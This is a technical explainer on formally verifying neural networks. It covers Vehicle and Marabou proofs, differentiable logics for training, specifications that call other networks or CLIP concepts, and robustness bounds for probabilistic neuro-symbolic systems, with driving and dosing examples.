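The first version of Vehicle exported only to Agda, which has no standard library for real numbers, so the Agda proof represents the car's positions as fractions. The 2026 version also exports to Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and the team proved the car safe in all four. Supporting each new prover took fewer than 1,000 lines of code in Vehicle, compared with about 64,000 for the parts that handle training and verification. Only the Agda and Rocq versions check the stored verdict, so Isabelle/HOL and Imandra users have to make sure themselves that nobody has replaced the network.

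The team then used Rocq for a system that changes continuously, a device that gives a patient repeated doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. A network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons chooses each dose from the drug's current blood concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The concentration must never exceed a safe limit.

After a dose, the concentration rises to a peak and then decays. In the model, doses must be at least as far apart as the time to the peak, so all earlier doses are already wearing off when a new one arrives. The network therefore only has to keep the current concentration plus the peak of the new dose within the limit, a condition that involves no calculus. The induction is again short, because after each dose the old drug contributes at most what it did when the dose was given, and the new drug at most its peak.

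In the team's example, the concentration limit is 30, and a dose D raises the concentration by at most about 0.0415 × D. At a concentration of 20, the network may therefore give a dose of at most about 240 in the model's units. The formula for the time of the peak contains a logarithm, which Marabou can't handle, so the specification uses rounded bounds that Rocq proves correct. The whole Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long.

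The two halves of the proof don't quite match at the limit itself. The team had to adapt the specification because of how Marabou handles strict inequalities. In the exported version, once the concentration is within 1% of the limit, the network only has to keep the dose below 0.001. At a concentration of exactly 30, such a dose could still raise the concentration by up to 0.00004, which the condition in the Rocq theorem forbids. The amount is medically irrelevant, but a joined proof is supposed to rule out this kind of mismatch.

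The specification is also silent about whether the treatment works. A network that always gave a minute dose would pass.

### What Vehicle can't express or prove

Vehicle can prove only what Marabou can, which excludes two kinds of specification. The first is a condition that multiplies variables together. For example, "the output times the reading is never positive" would express that the car always steers towards the centre. The user can rewrite this condition as two linear ones, one for readings left of the centre and one for readings right of it, but often no such rewrite exists.

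The other is a condition that mixes "for all" with "there exists", such as "for every current reading there is some previous reading at which the network does not change the velocity". A counterexample would be a current reading for which every previous reading fails, and Marabou can only search for single inputs. In both cases Vehicle rejects the specification and reports which part caused the problem, which helps when a specification has more than 300 lines.

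Daggitt and colleagues call the car a toy scenario, chosen because it fits in a paper. A real car has far more complicated dynamics, and its controller must also reach a destination and avoid obstacles. The example doesn't need a neural network, since the one-line program c(r′, r) = r − 2r′ satisfies Φ. They see the open problem as how to design systems whose safety-critical properties remain provable while the network optimises everything else. They also say that Vehicle doesn't easily apply to images and language, which lack clear specifications.

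Cordeiro and colleagues see the embedding gap as one of five problems that faster verification algorithms won't solve, and argue that all five belong to the design of programming languages. Their survey of tools, from early 2025, includes these four, with "yes" meaning that a tool addresses a problem at least partly:

| Problem | Vehicle | CAISAR | Marabou | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications with an exact meaning | yes | yes | no | no |
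| Embedding gap | yes | no | no | no |
| Differences between the verified and the deployed network | no | yes | yes | no |
| Proof certificates | no | no | yes | no |
| Training from the specification | yes | no | no | no |

The CAISAR platform translates one specification for many verifiers. The best verifier in the competitions covers none of the five problems. Vehicle and Marabou together cover all five, but connecting them doesn't yet combine their strengths because Vehicle uses Marabou's verdicts and not its certificates.

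The deployed network can differ from the verified one for reasons other than rounding. Before verification, engineers usually convert the trained network, partly by hand, into a standard file format called ONNX, and nobody verifies the conversion. ONNX also has no formal definition. Its documentation describes convolution, the central operation of most image classifiers, in a single sentence without mathematics. A hash of an ONNX file therefore doesn't fully determine what a computer will do with the file.

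Cordeiro and colleagues argue that the ideal solution would be a single language for training, specification and proof, whose type-checker would also check the proofs. They admit that such a language would be very hard to build and to get people to adopt. In the short term, they recommend keeping the existing tools and giving each a formal interface, so that every result comes with a precise statement of what the tool has established and, ideally, a certificate.

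### Training from the same specification

Networks often fail to learn a property like Φ from data alone, so Vehicle's remaining translation turns the specification into a loss for training. This technique, called differentiable logic, replaces each part of a formula with arithmetic. The result measures how badly the network violates the formula, and training can then reduce it.

One such logic, DL2, dates from 2019. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, give its main rules:

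| Formula | Loss |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(a − b, 0) |
| A and B | loss of A + loss of B |
| A or B | loss of A × loss of B |

To apply them to the car, write q for c(r′, r) + 2r′ − r and relax "<" to "≤". Φ then requires −1.25 ≤ q and q ≤ 1.25, and its loss is

max(−1.25 − q, 0) + max(q − 1.25, 0)

With readings of r = 1 metre and r′ = 2 metres, 2r′ − r is 3. An output of −1 gives q = 2 and a loss of 0.75. Lowering the output to −2 gives q = 1 and a loss of 0.

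Φ has to hold for all readings in the range, and a computer cannot add up the loss over infinitely many readings. Vehicle instead uses a method like adversarial training, with readings in place of images. Developers usually add the resulting loss to the ordinary loss on the training data. The team used Vehicle to train the drug dispenser's network in this way, but not the car's.

### Why a low loss is not a proof

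The induction requires Φ to hold at every pair of readings, but the loss covers only the pairs tested during the search. If q reaches 1.26 for even one pair, the loss there is only 0.01, but the car could end up a centimetre off the road with the worst wind and sensor errors.

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, measured how far training results and proofs can differ. In one experiment on small pictures of clothes and shoes, the specification required that no small change to a picture of clothing could make any kind of footwear score higher than the correct class, and that no small change to a picture of footwear could make any kind of clothing do so. The team trained networks with several logics, used a gradient-based search to look for counterexamples, and then tried to verify the networks with Vehicle and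 Marabou, allowing 30 seconds per picture. They averaged the results over five runs.

| Training | Correct on normal pictures | Withstood the attack | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No logic | 87.4% | 35.8% | 19.0% | 1.8% |
| DL2 | 86.9% | 99.8% | 31.0% | 36.6% |
| STL | 87.2% | 99.8% | 25.8% | 35.0% |
| QLL | 85.2% | 99.0% | 87.2% | 12.0% |

When networks were trained with DL2, the attack failed on 99.8% of the pictures, yet Marabou found counterexamples for about 32% of those it examined. Marabou examined only a random subset of the pictures, but that can't explain such a large difference. Anyone who relied only on the attack would have considered these networks almost perfectly safe.

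This may be partly because DL2's loss is exactly 0 wherever the formula holds. In the car example, the loss is flat for every q between −1.25 and 1.25, so a search that starts from a pair of readings that satisfies the formula has no slope to follow towards a pair that violates it.

QLL, or quantitative linear logic, is the team's own proposal. It keeps the sign, so that a ≤ b becomes a − b, and any value of 0 or less means "true". At q = 0, both halves of Φ have the value −1.25, and moving q in either direction visibly makes one of them worse. For "A and B", QLL uses a smooth version of the maximum of the two values a and b:

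(1/p) · log(eᵖᵃ + eᵖᵇ)

This approximation exceeds the true maximum by at most (log 2)/p, and a larger p brings it closer. With p = 5, Φ at q = 0 is −1.25 + 0.14 = −1.11.

The smooth maximum is designed to work around a theorem that Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020. Training works best if improving either part of an "and" always improves the whole, a property they call shadow-lifting. They showed that an operation with this property cannot both give the same result however one groups three or more parts and leave "A and A" equal to A. The plain maximum lacks shadow-lifting, since only the worse part counts. DL2's sum doubles the value of "A and A". In QLL, "A and A" exceeds A by (log 2)/p, which is small when p is large.

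STL, adapted from a logic for describing signals over time, also keeps the sign, but it did no better than DL2 on the clothing task. On a simpler robustness property for handwritten digits, STL and QLL tied at 93.4% proved, compared with 24.2% for DL2. Flinkow and colleagues say their experiments can't separate the effect of the sign from that of the smooth connectives.

QLL's advantage is also uneven. QLL reached 46.0% on a harder robustness property, with a standard deviation of 23 points between runs, and only 14.7% on pictures of dice. The paper's introduction gives 97.4% for the clothing task, but its results table gives 87.2%. The paper describes the experiments as purely demonstrative because the networks and data sets are small.

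A satisfactory QLL value isn't proof either, even at a single input. For "A or B", QLL uses a smooth minimum, which can be lower than the exact minimum. If A and B both have the value 0.1, both are false, but with p = 5 the smooth minimum is 0.1 − 0.14 = −0.04, so "A or B" counts as true. Flinkow and colleagues have no general bound that turns a measured loss into a guarantee about the original formula, and they consider this the main gap in their theory.

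Two other projects in 2026 worked on the theory behind such losses. Affeldt and colleagues defined six differentiable logics in Rocq, including DL2 and STL, and checked by machine which of them have properties such as shadow-lifting. In doing so, they found and corrected errors in earlier publications. Their results make the translation from formula to loss more trustworthy, but they don't show whether a particular network has learned the formula.

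Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, tried to give every value of the loss a logical meaning. DL2 guaranteed that a formula holds exactly when its loss is 0, which they consider of little use because in practice the loss never quite reaches 0. In their logic, proofs have numerical strengths, and they prove that e^(−loss) equals the degree to which the specification holds. A loss of 0 corresponds to a degree of 1, and a loss of 0.75 to about 0.47. So far the theorem covers only formulas without "for all", so it applies to a claim about the controller's response to one pair of readings, but not to a claim about every pair the car might meet.

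## Stop signs: specifications that contain neural networks

The car in the crosswind had two inputs, both positions in metres, so engineers could write down exactly what a good controller does. A camera instead delivers thousands of pixel values, none of which means much alone. Nobody knows how to write even a simple rule like "slow down when a stop sign comes into view" as a condition on pixels, because the formula would have to cover every position, angle, shape and colour in which a stop sign can appear. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) point out in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that such a formula would itself be a stop-sign detector.

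### A formula that calls a network

Their solution is to train a second network to recognise stop signs and let the formula call it. They call this a specification network, because it stands for a concept that logic can't define. Their language for such formulas, NESAL (Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language), borrows its layout from Hoare logic, a notation from 1969 for stating what a program guarantees. A precondition comes first, then the calls to the networks, then a postcondition:

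```
{ x1 = x2 }
  y1 ← f(x1)  ∧  y2 ← g(x2)
{ y2 = yes  →  y1 = decelerate }
```

The network under test, f, maps a camera picture to "left", "right", "accelerate" or "decelerate", and g is the specification network. The precondition requires both networks to receive the same picture.

To check the formula, the verifier receives a query with one variable for each neuron in the two networks and one constraint that determines that neuron's value. The query also includes the precondition and the negated postcondition. The verifier handles the neuron constraints the same way whichever network they came from.

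A picture with only two pixels is enough to show this. Let a and b, both between 0 and 1, be the redness of the left and right pixel, and take

g = max(0, a + b − 1), f = max(0, a − 0.2)

Suppose g reports a stop sign when its output is at least 0.5, and the car brakes when f is at least 0.3. A counterexample would need g ≥ 0.5 and f < 0.3. If g ≥ 0.5, then a + b ≥ 1.5. Since b is at most 1, a must be at least 0.5, which makes f at least 0.3. The car therefore brakes whenever g reports a sign.

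Xie and colleagues built their prototype on Marabou, which at the time accepted only one network per query. Their changes to Marabou were small: a richer input language, a record of which variable belongs to which network, and counterexamples that cover several networks. VNN-LIB also allowed only one network per query, which Cordeiro and colleagues complained about, until version 2.0 removed the restriction.

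### What the experiments proved

The team tested three properties on handwritten digits (the MNIST data set) and on ten classes of German traffic signs:

- **Agreement.** If a network trained to detect one class reports that class, f reports it too. This is a simplified form of the stop-sign property.
- **Confidence.** If a picture resembles the training data and f puts it in class c, f does so with high confidence.
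- **Equivalence.** The outputs of two networks never differ by more than a small ε.

| Property | Pictures | Hidden layers of f | Hidden layers of g | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Digits, 28 × 28 | 3 of 10 neurons | 3 of 10 | Counterexamples, one timeout |
| Agreement | Signs, 16 × 16 | 3 of 12 | 3 of 5 | Proved |
| Confidence | Digits, 14 × 14 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | Counterexamples |
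| Confidence | Signs, 16 × 16 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | Counterexamples |
| Equivalence | Digits, 28 × 28 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 | Counterexamples |
| Equivalence | Signs, 16 × 16 | 3 of 35 | 3 of 35 | Counterexamples |

With five sets of networks and various limits for ε and the confidence, this came to 2,200 tasks. All but one finished within 30 minutes on a laptop. But even the largest pair of networks had only 210 hidden neurons in total, fewer than a single ACAS Xu network. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* counts the method among those that can't scale to large inputs and networks because they depend on solvers.

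Only 50 of the 2,200 tasks ended in a proof, all of them for agreement on traffic signs, and these proofs are probably vacuous. The IJCAI version of *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* suggests that the specification networks never detected their signs at such a low resolution. An if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the property would then hold whatever f does. In the two-pixel example, if g's threshold were 1.5 instead of 0.5, g would never report a sign, because its value never exceeds 1, and a car without brakes would satisfy the specification.

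Logicians call this vacuous truth. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), Beer and colleagues described the problem for hardware and software verification in 2001, and commercial tools now check for it routinely. The usual remedy is a second query. *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a tool that, whenever a requirement "if A, then B" passes, checks whether A can happen. For the traffic signs, Marabou would have to search for any picture on which g outputs yes. This query is easier than the original because it doesn't involve f, but the picture it finds might be noise. Running g on a few hundred photographs of the sign is a better check and needs no verifier.

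### Who checks the specification?

Suppose someone does prove the stop-sign formula, and not vacuously. To conclude that the car slows down for every stop sign, they need two premises:

- **Detection.** For every picture of a stop sign, g answers yes.
- **Agreement.** Whenever g answers yes, f decelerates.

The verifier proves that f and g agree, but it can't prove that they detect the sign, because that would require the formula that nobody can write. In the two-pixel example, a sign whose left half is in shadow might have a = 0.3 and b = 0.9. Then g is 0.2 and f is 0.1, so g doesn't detect the sign and the car doesn't stop. The proof is still correct because it doesn't cover this picture.

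The guarantee does not cover any stop sign that g misses. A false alarm makes the requirement stricter, because f must then brake for, say, a red billboard. For safety, a specification network should therefore report a stop sign when in doubt, but if it does so too readily, every sensible driving network will fail verification.

The proof adds little to ordinary testing on photographs that testers already have. If g recognises 990 of 1,000 photographed stop signs, agreement guarantees that f slows down for those 990, but running f on the same photographs would show this with far less effort. The proof is more useful for images outside that set, such as slightly altered versions of the 990, provided g still recognises them. It also helps when many driving networks share one specification network, because testers can then put all their effort into g and need only a new proof of agreement when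 someone retrains f.

Xie and colleagues suggest public repositories of specification networks, and reference networks from regulators or certification bodies such as Germany's TÜV. A regulator could test its network on far more photographs than one manufacturer could collect. That would make detection more credible, though its credibility would still rest on tests.

They also warn that both networks may share an error. They advise training g on different data from f and preferably giving it a different architecture. This should help against quirks of a single data set, such as a camera that makes every red look orange, but it helps less with pictures that are hard for any network, such as a sign half covered in snow. The experiments mostly did not follow the advice about architecture, since f and g had the same hidden layers in five of the six rows above.

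appliedAI's *Neuro Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, a short review of the work by a German institute, considers training and verifying the reference networks a challenge of its own. The reviewer wonders whether developers could train them jointly with the network under test. This would probably make agreement easier to prove, but it would also give up the independence that makes agreement worth proving.

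### Counterexamples that no camera would produce

The stop-sign formula covers every possible combination of pixel values, and nearly all of these look like television static. If g classifies an image of static as a stop sign and f doesn't brake, the verifier reports a counterexample that would never occur on a road.

Xie and colleagues reply with another specification network, an autoencoder. This is a network trained to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrow layer. It copies familiar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a small copying error suggests a realistic picture. If A is the autoencoder, d the largest difference in any pixel and P the property of interest, the new postcondition is

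d(x, A(x)) ≤ ε → P(x, f(x))

The team compared the confidence property on digits with and without this condition. Without it, they couldn't find any counterexamples that looked like the original data. The two counterexamples they print for the version with the condition are much closer to real digits.

This is a clear improvement for debugging, but it is weaker as part of a safety proof. The autoencoder for digits had ten hidden neurons for 196 pixels, so every picture it accepts lies close to a set with at most ten dimensions, but nothing guarantees that this set contains only digits. Rejecting a realistic picture is a more serious error. If the autoencoder copies a snow-covered stop sign badly, the formula classifies the picture as unrealistic and does not require f to brake.

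Other researchers generate images instead of filtering them. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark in which a generator takes the distance to a vehicle ahead and four other numbers that vary the surroundings, and produces an image of the road scene. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the specification requires the estimate to match the input distance. The verifier treats the two networks as one with only five inputs. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a similar approach for a driving controller, with eight numbers in place of the pixels.

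These proofs cover only images the generator can produce. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges that such a specification is only as good as the generator's match to reality, and recommends that people inspect the generated changes and the counterexamples. Engineers can also leave images out of the proof and model perception errors statistically, as researchers have done for an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway.

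### Concepts from a vision-language model

Training a separate network for every concept is laborious. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, took their concepts from CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions. CLIP turns a picture or a sentence into a vector of 512 numbers, and a picture's vector points in nearly the same direction as the vector of a fitting caption. To get a vector for "metallic" without labelling any pictures, the team averaged the vectors of captions such as "a photo of a metallic object".

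Their specification language compares the strength of two concepts. For example,

predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears

requires that whenever the classifier answers "truck", the picture is closer to "wheels" than to "ears". The classifier was a ResNet18, a common image network, with ten classes and 96.7% accuracy. It splits into an encoder, which turns the picture into 512 numbers, and a head, a single linear layer that picks the class. The team fitted a linear map from the encoder's numbers to CLIP's.

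This makes the proofs cheap. If z is the mapped vector of a picture, and w and e are the vectors for "wheels" and "ears", all scaled to length 1, then "wheels > ears" means

z · (w − e) > 0

which is linear in z (scaling z doesn't affect the sign). The head and the map are linear too, so an ordinary solver settled each specification in a few seconds. Neither the ResNet's encoder nor CLIP's appears in the query.

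The solver also needs a set of vectors to search, and nobody knows how to describe exactly the set that real pictures produce. Mangal and colleagues used boxes that run from the smallest to the largest value of each number over a group of pictures, but these include too many vectors. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and "wheels > ears" means that the first exceeds the second. Two truck pictures with vectors (2, 1) and (5, 3) both satisfy this, but their box also contains (2, 3), which doesn't. If the head answers "truck" there, the solver reports a counterexample that may match no picture.

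In the experiments, the properties held only in small regions. The team divided the truck and car pictures into 21 smaller boxes. Three boxes satisfied every specification, and each had shrunk to a single point.

Mangal and colleagues state that the proofs are sound only relative to CLIP's representation of each concept and to the map. They tested both on labelled pictures, and the map isn't exact. In one case, the ResNet classified a plane as a ship. CLIP classified the same picture correctly, but labelled it a ship when given the ResNet's vector through the map. Reading the concepts from the classifier's own encoder carries the encoder's mistakes into the specification. If an altered picture of a cat produces the vector of a truck, the head outputs "truck", the vector is closer to "wheels" than to "ears", and the specification still holds.

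### From proofs to monitors and attacks

In a follow-up on the same kind of classifier, *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) found that the encoder, which the proofs had left out, was responsible for about 90% of the errors caused by adversarial changes. They replaced proofs with a method that checks each new picture against records of which concept comparisons usually hold for correct and for incorrect answers. This caught errors with about 80% accuracy, which is useful as a warning but far from a guarantee.

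*Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) sketches a monitor for an experimental NASA rover that must follow a path until it reaches a traffic cone. A language model helps turn the English requirement into temporal logic, a logic for statements about the order of events. CLIP then determines from each camera image whether the rover is on the path and whether it has reached the cone, counting a similarity above 0.4 as "yes". The monitor checks only images that the rover records, so it avoids the problem of unrealistic inputs, but it can't guarantee that the rover will meet the requirement on its next drive.

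In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) return to the logical question of which smallest set of concepts is enough to keep the classifier's answer when all the others are erased. For some pictures of ships, "harbour" alone was enough, which suggests that the classifier relies on the background. With 18 concepts, checking that one is enough would mean trying all 2¹⁷ combinations of the rest. They instead run the classifier once, assuming that restoring an erased concept never changes the original answer. Only experiments support this assumption, and therefore the claim that a set of concepts is enough.

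Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, criticise both earlier sources of concepts. Separate networks like those of Xie and colleagues need extra training and have no connection to what the classifier has learned, while CLIP is imprecise about small visual differences such as circle and octagon. They attach simple linear detectors to the classifier's own hidden layers and write rules such as

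red ∧ octagonal ⇒ stop sign

An attack then searches for a small change to a picture after which the network detects red and an octagon but no stop sign. Detectors inside the classifier can expose inconsistent reasoning, but if the goal is evidence that the classifier correctly identifies what is on the road, the detector should be as independent of it as possible.

Using the rules in training helped a little. Dankworth and colleagues pasted a small coloured rectangle into the traffic-sign pictures of each class, so that networks could learn the rectangle instead of the sign. A vision transformer trained this way scored only 0.13 out of 1 on normal pictures. Retraining on ordinary adversarial pictures raised the score to 0.926, and retraining on pictures that broke the rules raised it to 0.939. But the network retrained with the rules scored only 0.68 against ordinary attacks, compared with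 0.89 for the one retrained on ordinary adversarial pictures.

They chose not to judge a network by how often it obeys the rules, because it can obey a rule without having learned the concepts in it. For example, a network that has learned only the rectangles may never detect "red" or "octagonal", and it then obeys the stop-sign rule perfectly.

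## Traffic rules over camera images: verifying probabilistic reasoning

The stop-sign formulas turned each detector's output into a yes or no. Many neuro-symbolic systems instead keep the probabilities, and a symbolic component calculates with them. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) showed how to verify such a system in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, using a self-driving car as their example.

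Two networks receive the same dashcam image. An object detector outputs the probability of a red light and the probability of a car stopped in front. An action selector outputs the probabilities of braking and accelerating. The symbolic component then calculates how probable it is that the following rule holds:

(red ∨ car ⇒ brake) ∧ (accelerate ⇔ ¬brake)

The car must brake for a red light or a car in front, and must take exactly one of the two actions. Manginas and colleagues call the system robust on an image if the probability that both rules hold stays above 0.5 under every permitted small change to the pixels.

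### Weighted model counting

A model of a formula is a combination of true and false values that satisfies it. Weighted model counting multiplies the probabilities of the values in each model and adds up the products:

WMC(φ) = Σ_{ω ⊨ φ} ∏_{v ∈ ω} p(v) · ∏_{v ∉ ω} (1 − p(v))

Here ω runs through the models of φ, and "v ∈ ω" means that the variable v is true in that model. The traffic rule has five models. Suppose the networks output 0.7 for brake, 0.3 for accelerate, 0.6 for a red light and 0.8 for a car in front:

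| Red light | Car in front | Action | Weight, one choice of action | Weight, four independent variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | brake | 0.336 | 0.2352 |
| yes | no | brake | 0.084 | 0.0588 |
| no | yes | brake | 0.224 | 0.1568 |
| no | no | brake | 0.056 | 0.0392 |
| no | no | accelerate | 0.024 | 0.0072 |
| Total | | | 0.724 | 0.4972 |

The last column follows the general formula, which treats "brake" and "accelerate" as independent events and so assigns a probability of 0.42 to the car doing both or neither, which breaks the rule. The other column treats them as the two outcomes of one choice. Manginas and colleagues state the general formula, but their circuit computes 0.724. This is correct for their system because the action selector ends in a softmax, so its two probabilities always sum to 1. The difference matters here because only one of the two totals is above 0.5.

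Both columns treat the red light and the car as independent, although cars tend to stop at red lights.

### From the rule to a circuit

Listing the models takes too long in larger systems, because each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations. Knowledge compilation rewrites the formula once as a circuit of sums and products. Each new image then needs only one pass through the circuit.

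A compiler rewrites "red or car" as "red, or else no red but a car". These alternatives exclude each other, so adding their probabilities is correct and gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92. Replacing the original "or" with a plus sign would give 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, which is too large to be a probability. The compiler also arranges each "and" so that its parts share no variables, which makes multiplication correct.

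For the traffic rule there are two cases. If the car brakes, the rule holds whatever is on the road. If it accelerates, the rule holds only when there is neither a red light nor a car in front. Hence

p = brake + accelerate × (1 − red) × (1 − car)

which gives 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724.

Compilation saves much more computation on a common test problem, adding handwritten digits. Five digits have 100,000 possible combinations, but a circuit that adds one digit at a time computes only the probability of each running total, which takes 940 multiplications.

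The saving isn't guaranteed, because some formulas produce exponentially large circuits. According to *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026), one of the more capable compilers can handle the rules of a 6 × 6 Sudoku but not those of the usual 9 × 9. Weighted model counting is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem, and *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) notes that even approximating the count with probabilistic guarantees is NP-hard.

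### Bounding the probability

Now suppose that small changes to the image let the four outputs vary: car between 0.7 and 0.9, red between 0.5 and 0.7, brake between 0.6 and 0.8, and accelerate between 0.2 and 0.4. Interval bound propagation works through the circuit one operation at a time:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − car | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 1 − red | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| (1 − red) × (1 − car) | 0.03 | 0.15 |
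| accelerate × (1 − red) × (1 − car) | 0.006 | 0.06 |
| p | 0.606 | 0.86 |

The lower bound is above 0.5, so the system is robust on this image. But the lower bound combines a brake probability of 0.6 with an accelerate probability of 0.2, and the upper bound combines 0.8 with 0.4. Neither pair adds up to 1, so the network can't produce them. Writing accelerate as 1 − brake gives

p = brake + (1 − brake) × (1 − red) × (1 − car)

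This expression rises with brake and falls with red and car, so its lowest value is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.612 and its highest is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.83. Interval arithmetic would still return 0.606 and 0.86 after the substitution, because it treats "brake" and "1 − brake" as unrelated quantities.

The loss can be much larger when a formula uses its variables several times. If two independent events have probabilities x and y, the probability that exactly one happens is x(1 − y) + y(1 − x). When x and y both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the true range is 0.48 to 0.52, but plain interval arithmetic gives 0.32 to 0.72.

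### Why exact bounds are hard

If all variables but one stay fixed, the circuit's result is a straight line in the remaining variable, so the result is highest at one end of that variable's range. Moving each variable in turn to the end that gives the higher result leads to a corner, where every variable is at one of its limits. The same holds for the lowest value. An exact method therefore only has to check corners, but n variables have 2ⁿ of them. Adding five digits involves 50 probabilities, ten for each image, and so about 10¹⁵ corners.

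The best corner is easy to see for the traffic rule. It is less obvious in the formula for "exactly one event", where raising x increases the probability only if y is below one half, so the best endpoint for one variable depends on the others.

Without a compiled circuit, each corner also requires a weighted model count. Manginas and colleagues therefore describe the full problem as NP^#P-hard. NP^#P contains the problems that an NP search could solve if it could get the answer to any counting question in a single step. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification*, the version published in September 2025, classifies a yes-or-no form of the problem more exactly, as NP^PP-complete. PP is the class of problems that involve deciding whether a majority of cases satisfy a condition.

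*The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* gives a standard NP^PP-complete problem, E-MAJSAT, the problem of deciding whether some of a formula's variables can be set so that most settings of the rest make the formula true. In the traffic rule, the variable to set is the car's action. If the car brakes, all four combinations of "red" and "car" satisfy the rule, and if it accelerates, only one does, so the answer is yes. This becomes a question about bounds if "brake" ranges from 0 to 1 and "red" and "car" are fixed at ½. Each corner then sets "brake" to true or false, and p is the share of the four combinations that satisfy the rule. The maximum of p exceeds ½ exactly when the answer to E-MAJSAT is yes. The same translation works for any formula, so a fast method for computing exact bounds would also solve E-MAJSAT fast.

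Compilation does the counting once in advance, so only the search over corners has to be repeated for each image. *Solving Satisfiability Modulo Counting Exactly with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) uses circuits to solve a related family of NP^PP-complete problems exactly, with supply-chain planning as an example.

### Networks and rule in one file

Manginas and colleagues avoid the search by accepting looser bounds. A verifier can treat a circuit of sums, differences and products as a few more network layers. They join the outputs of both networks into one list, pass the list to the circuit, and export everything from the machine-learning library PyTorch as a single ONNX file. The bound-propagation tool auto_LiRPA then calculates bounds on p directly from the range of the pixels, so they don't have to derive separate ranges for "red" or "brake" first. The specification is then a single inequality,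 p > 0.5.

The rule is now inside the file, so a compiler bug changes what the verifier proves. *XLOG* (2026) describes a reasoning engine that accepts a compiled circuit only after a solver has proved it equivalent to the source formula. If the four variables could take any values, such a check would reject the short traffic circuit, because when "brake" and "accelerate" are both true, the circuit returns true and the rule is false. It would accept the circuit if the formula's background knowledge stated that the actions exclude each other. *Neuro-symbolic learning over OWL 2 DL via consequence-based compilation to differentiable circuits* (2026) includes a proof in the theorem prover Lean 4 that the weighted model count of its compiled circuits equals the intended probability.

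### Adding up to six digits

The team measured how the method scales on sums of two to six handwritten digits. A small convolutional network reads each digit, with 98% accuracy, and the circuit calculates the probability of each possible sum. They compared three approaches:

- The interval method runs interval bound propagation through the networks and the circuit together.
- The hybrid method uses interval bounds for the network and then has the optimiser Gurobi find the exact extremes of the circuit's polynomial.
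- Marabou checks only the digit network, because it did not support softmax and some other operations in the full system.

The first two approaches gave these results for pixel changes of up to 0.001. The bounds on the probability of the correct sum are averages.

| Digits | Interval bounds | Robust | Hybrid bounds | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.871–0.982 | 90.60% | 0.871–0.981 | 90.60% |
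| 3 | 0.815–0.974 | 86.11% | 0.815–0.972 | 86.17% |
| 4 | 0.763–0.965 | 81.21% | 0.764–0.962 | 81.33% |
| 5 | 0.716–0.958 | 76.67% | 0.731–0.928 | 78.31% |

For sums of five digits, the hybrid method proved robustness for about 33 more of the 2,000 sums than the interval method did. However, its running time grew exponentially faster, even though Gurobi could use up to 1,024 threads and the interval method used one. With changes of up to 0.01, the hybrid method finished no sums of five or six digits within 72 hours. Marabou needed 314 seconds on average to check one digit image.

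These results show that the bounds lose little tightness in the circuit, at least for small perturbations. The bounds may still be loose overall, because the hybrid method also starts from interval bounds for the network. The experiments compare the crudest kind of bound propagation with exact solvers and omit the methods in between, such as the adjustable slopes and branch and bound of α,β-CROWN. Manginas and colleagues leave tighter bounds and certified training to future work.

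### Driving images

For the traffic rule, the team used ROAD-R, a set of 22 dashcam videos with labels for road users and their actions. They took a frame every two seconds and kept the 3,143 in which the car obeyed the rule. Each frame has 240 by 320 pixels in three colour channels, or 230,400 input values. They trained the two six-layer networks on 80% of the frames. On the remaining 20%, the object detector was 97.2% accurate and the action selector 96.3%.

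| Largest change per value | Robust | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% | 0.091 |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% | 0.092 |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% | 0.091 |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% | 0.092 |
| 0.001 | 0.00% | 0.092 |

The speed is impressive for inputs of this size, but the perturbations are tiny. One step in an ordinary image's colour values, about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, is four times the largest perturbation in the table. If the network received such images directly, each input set would contain only the original image. The proofs therefore provide almost no assurance about rain, glare or a sticker on a traffic light.

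The zero in the last row means that the interval bounds were too loose to prove anything, not that an attack exists for every image. The circuit is so small that nearly all of this looseness comes from the networks, and the hybrid method gave almost the same results.

### Other guarantees for perception with reasoning

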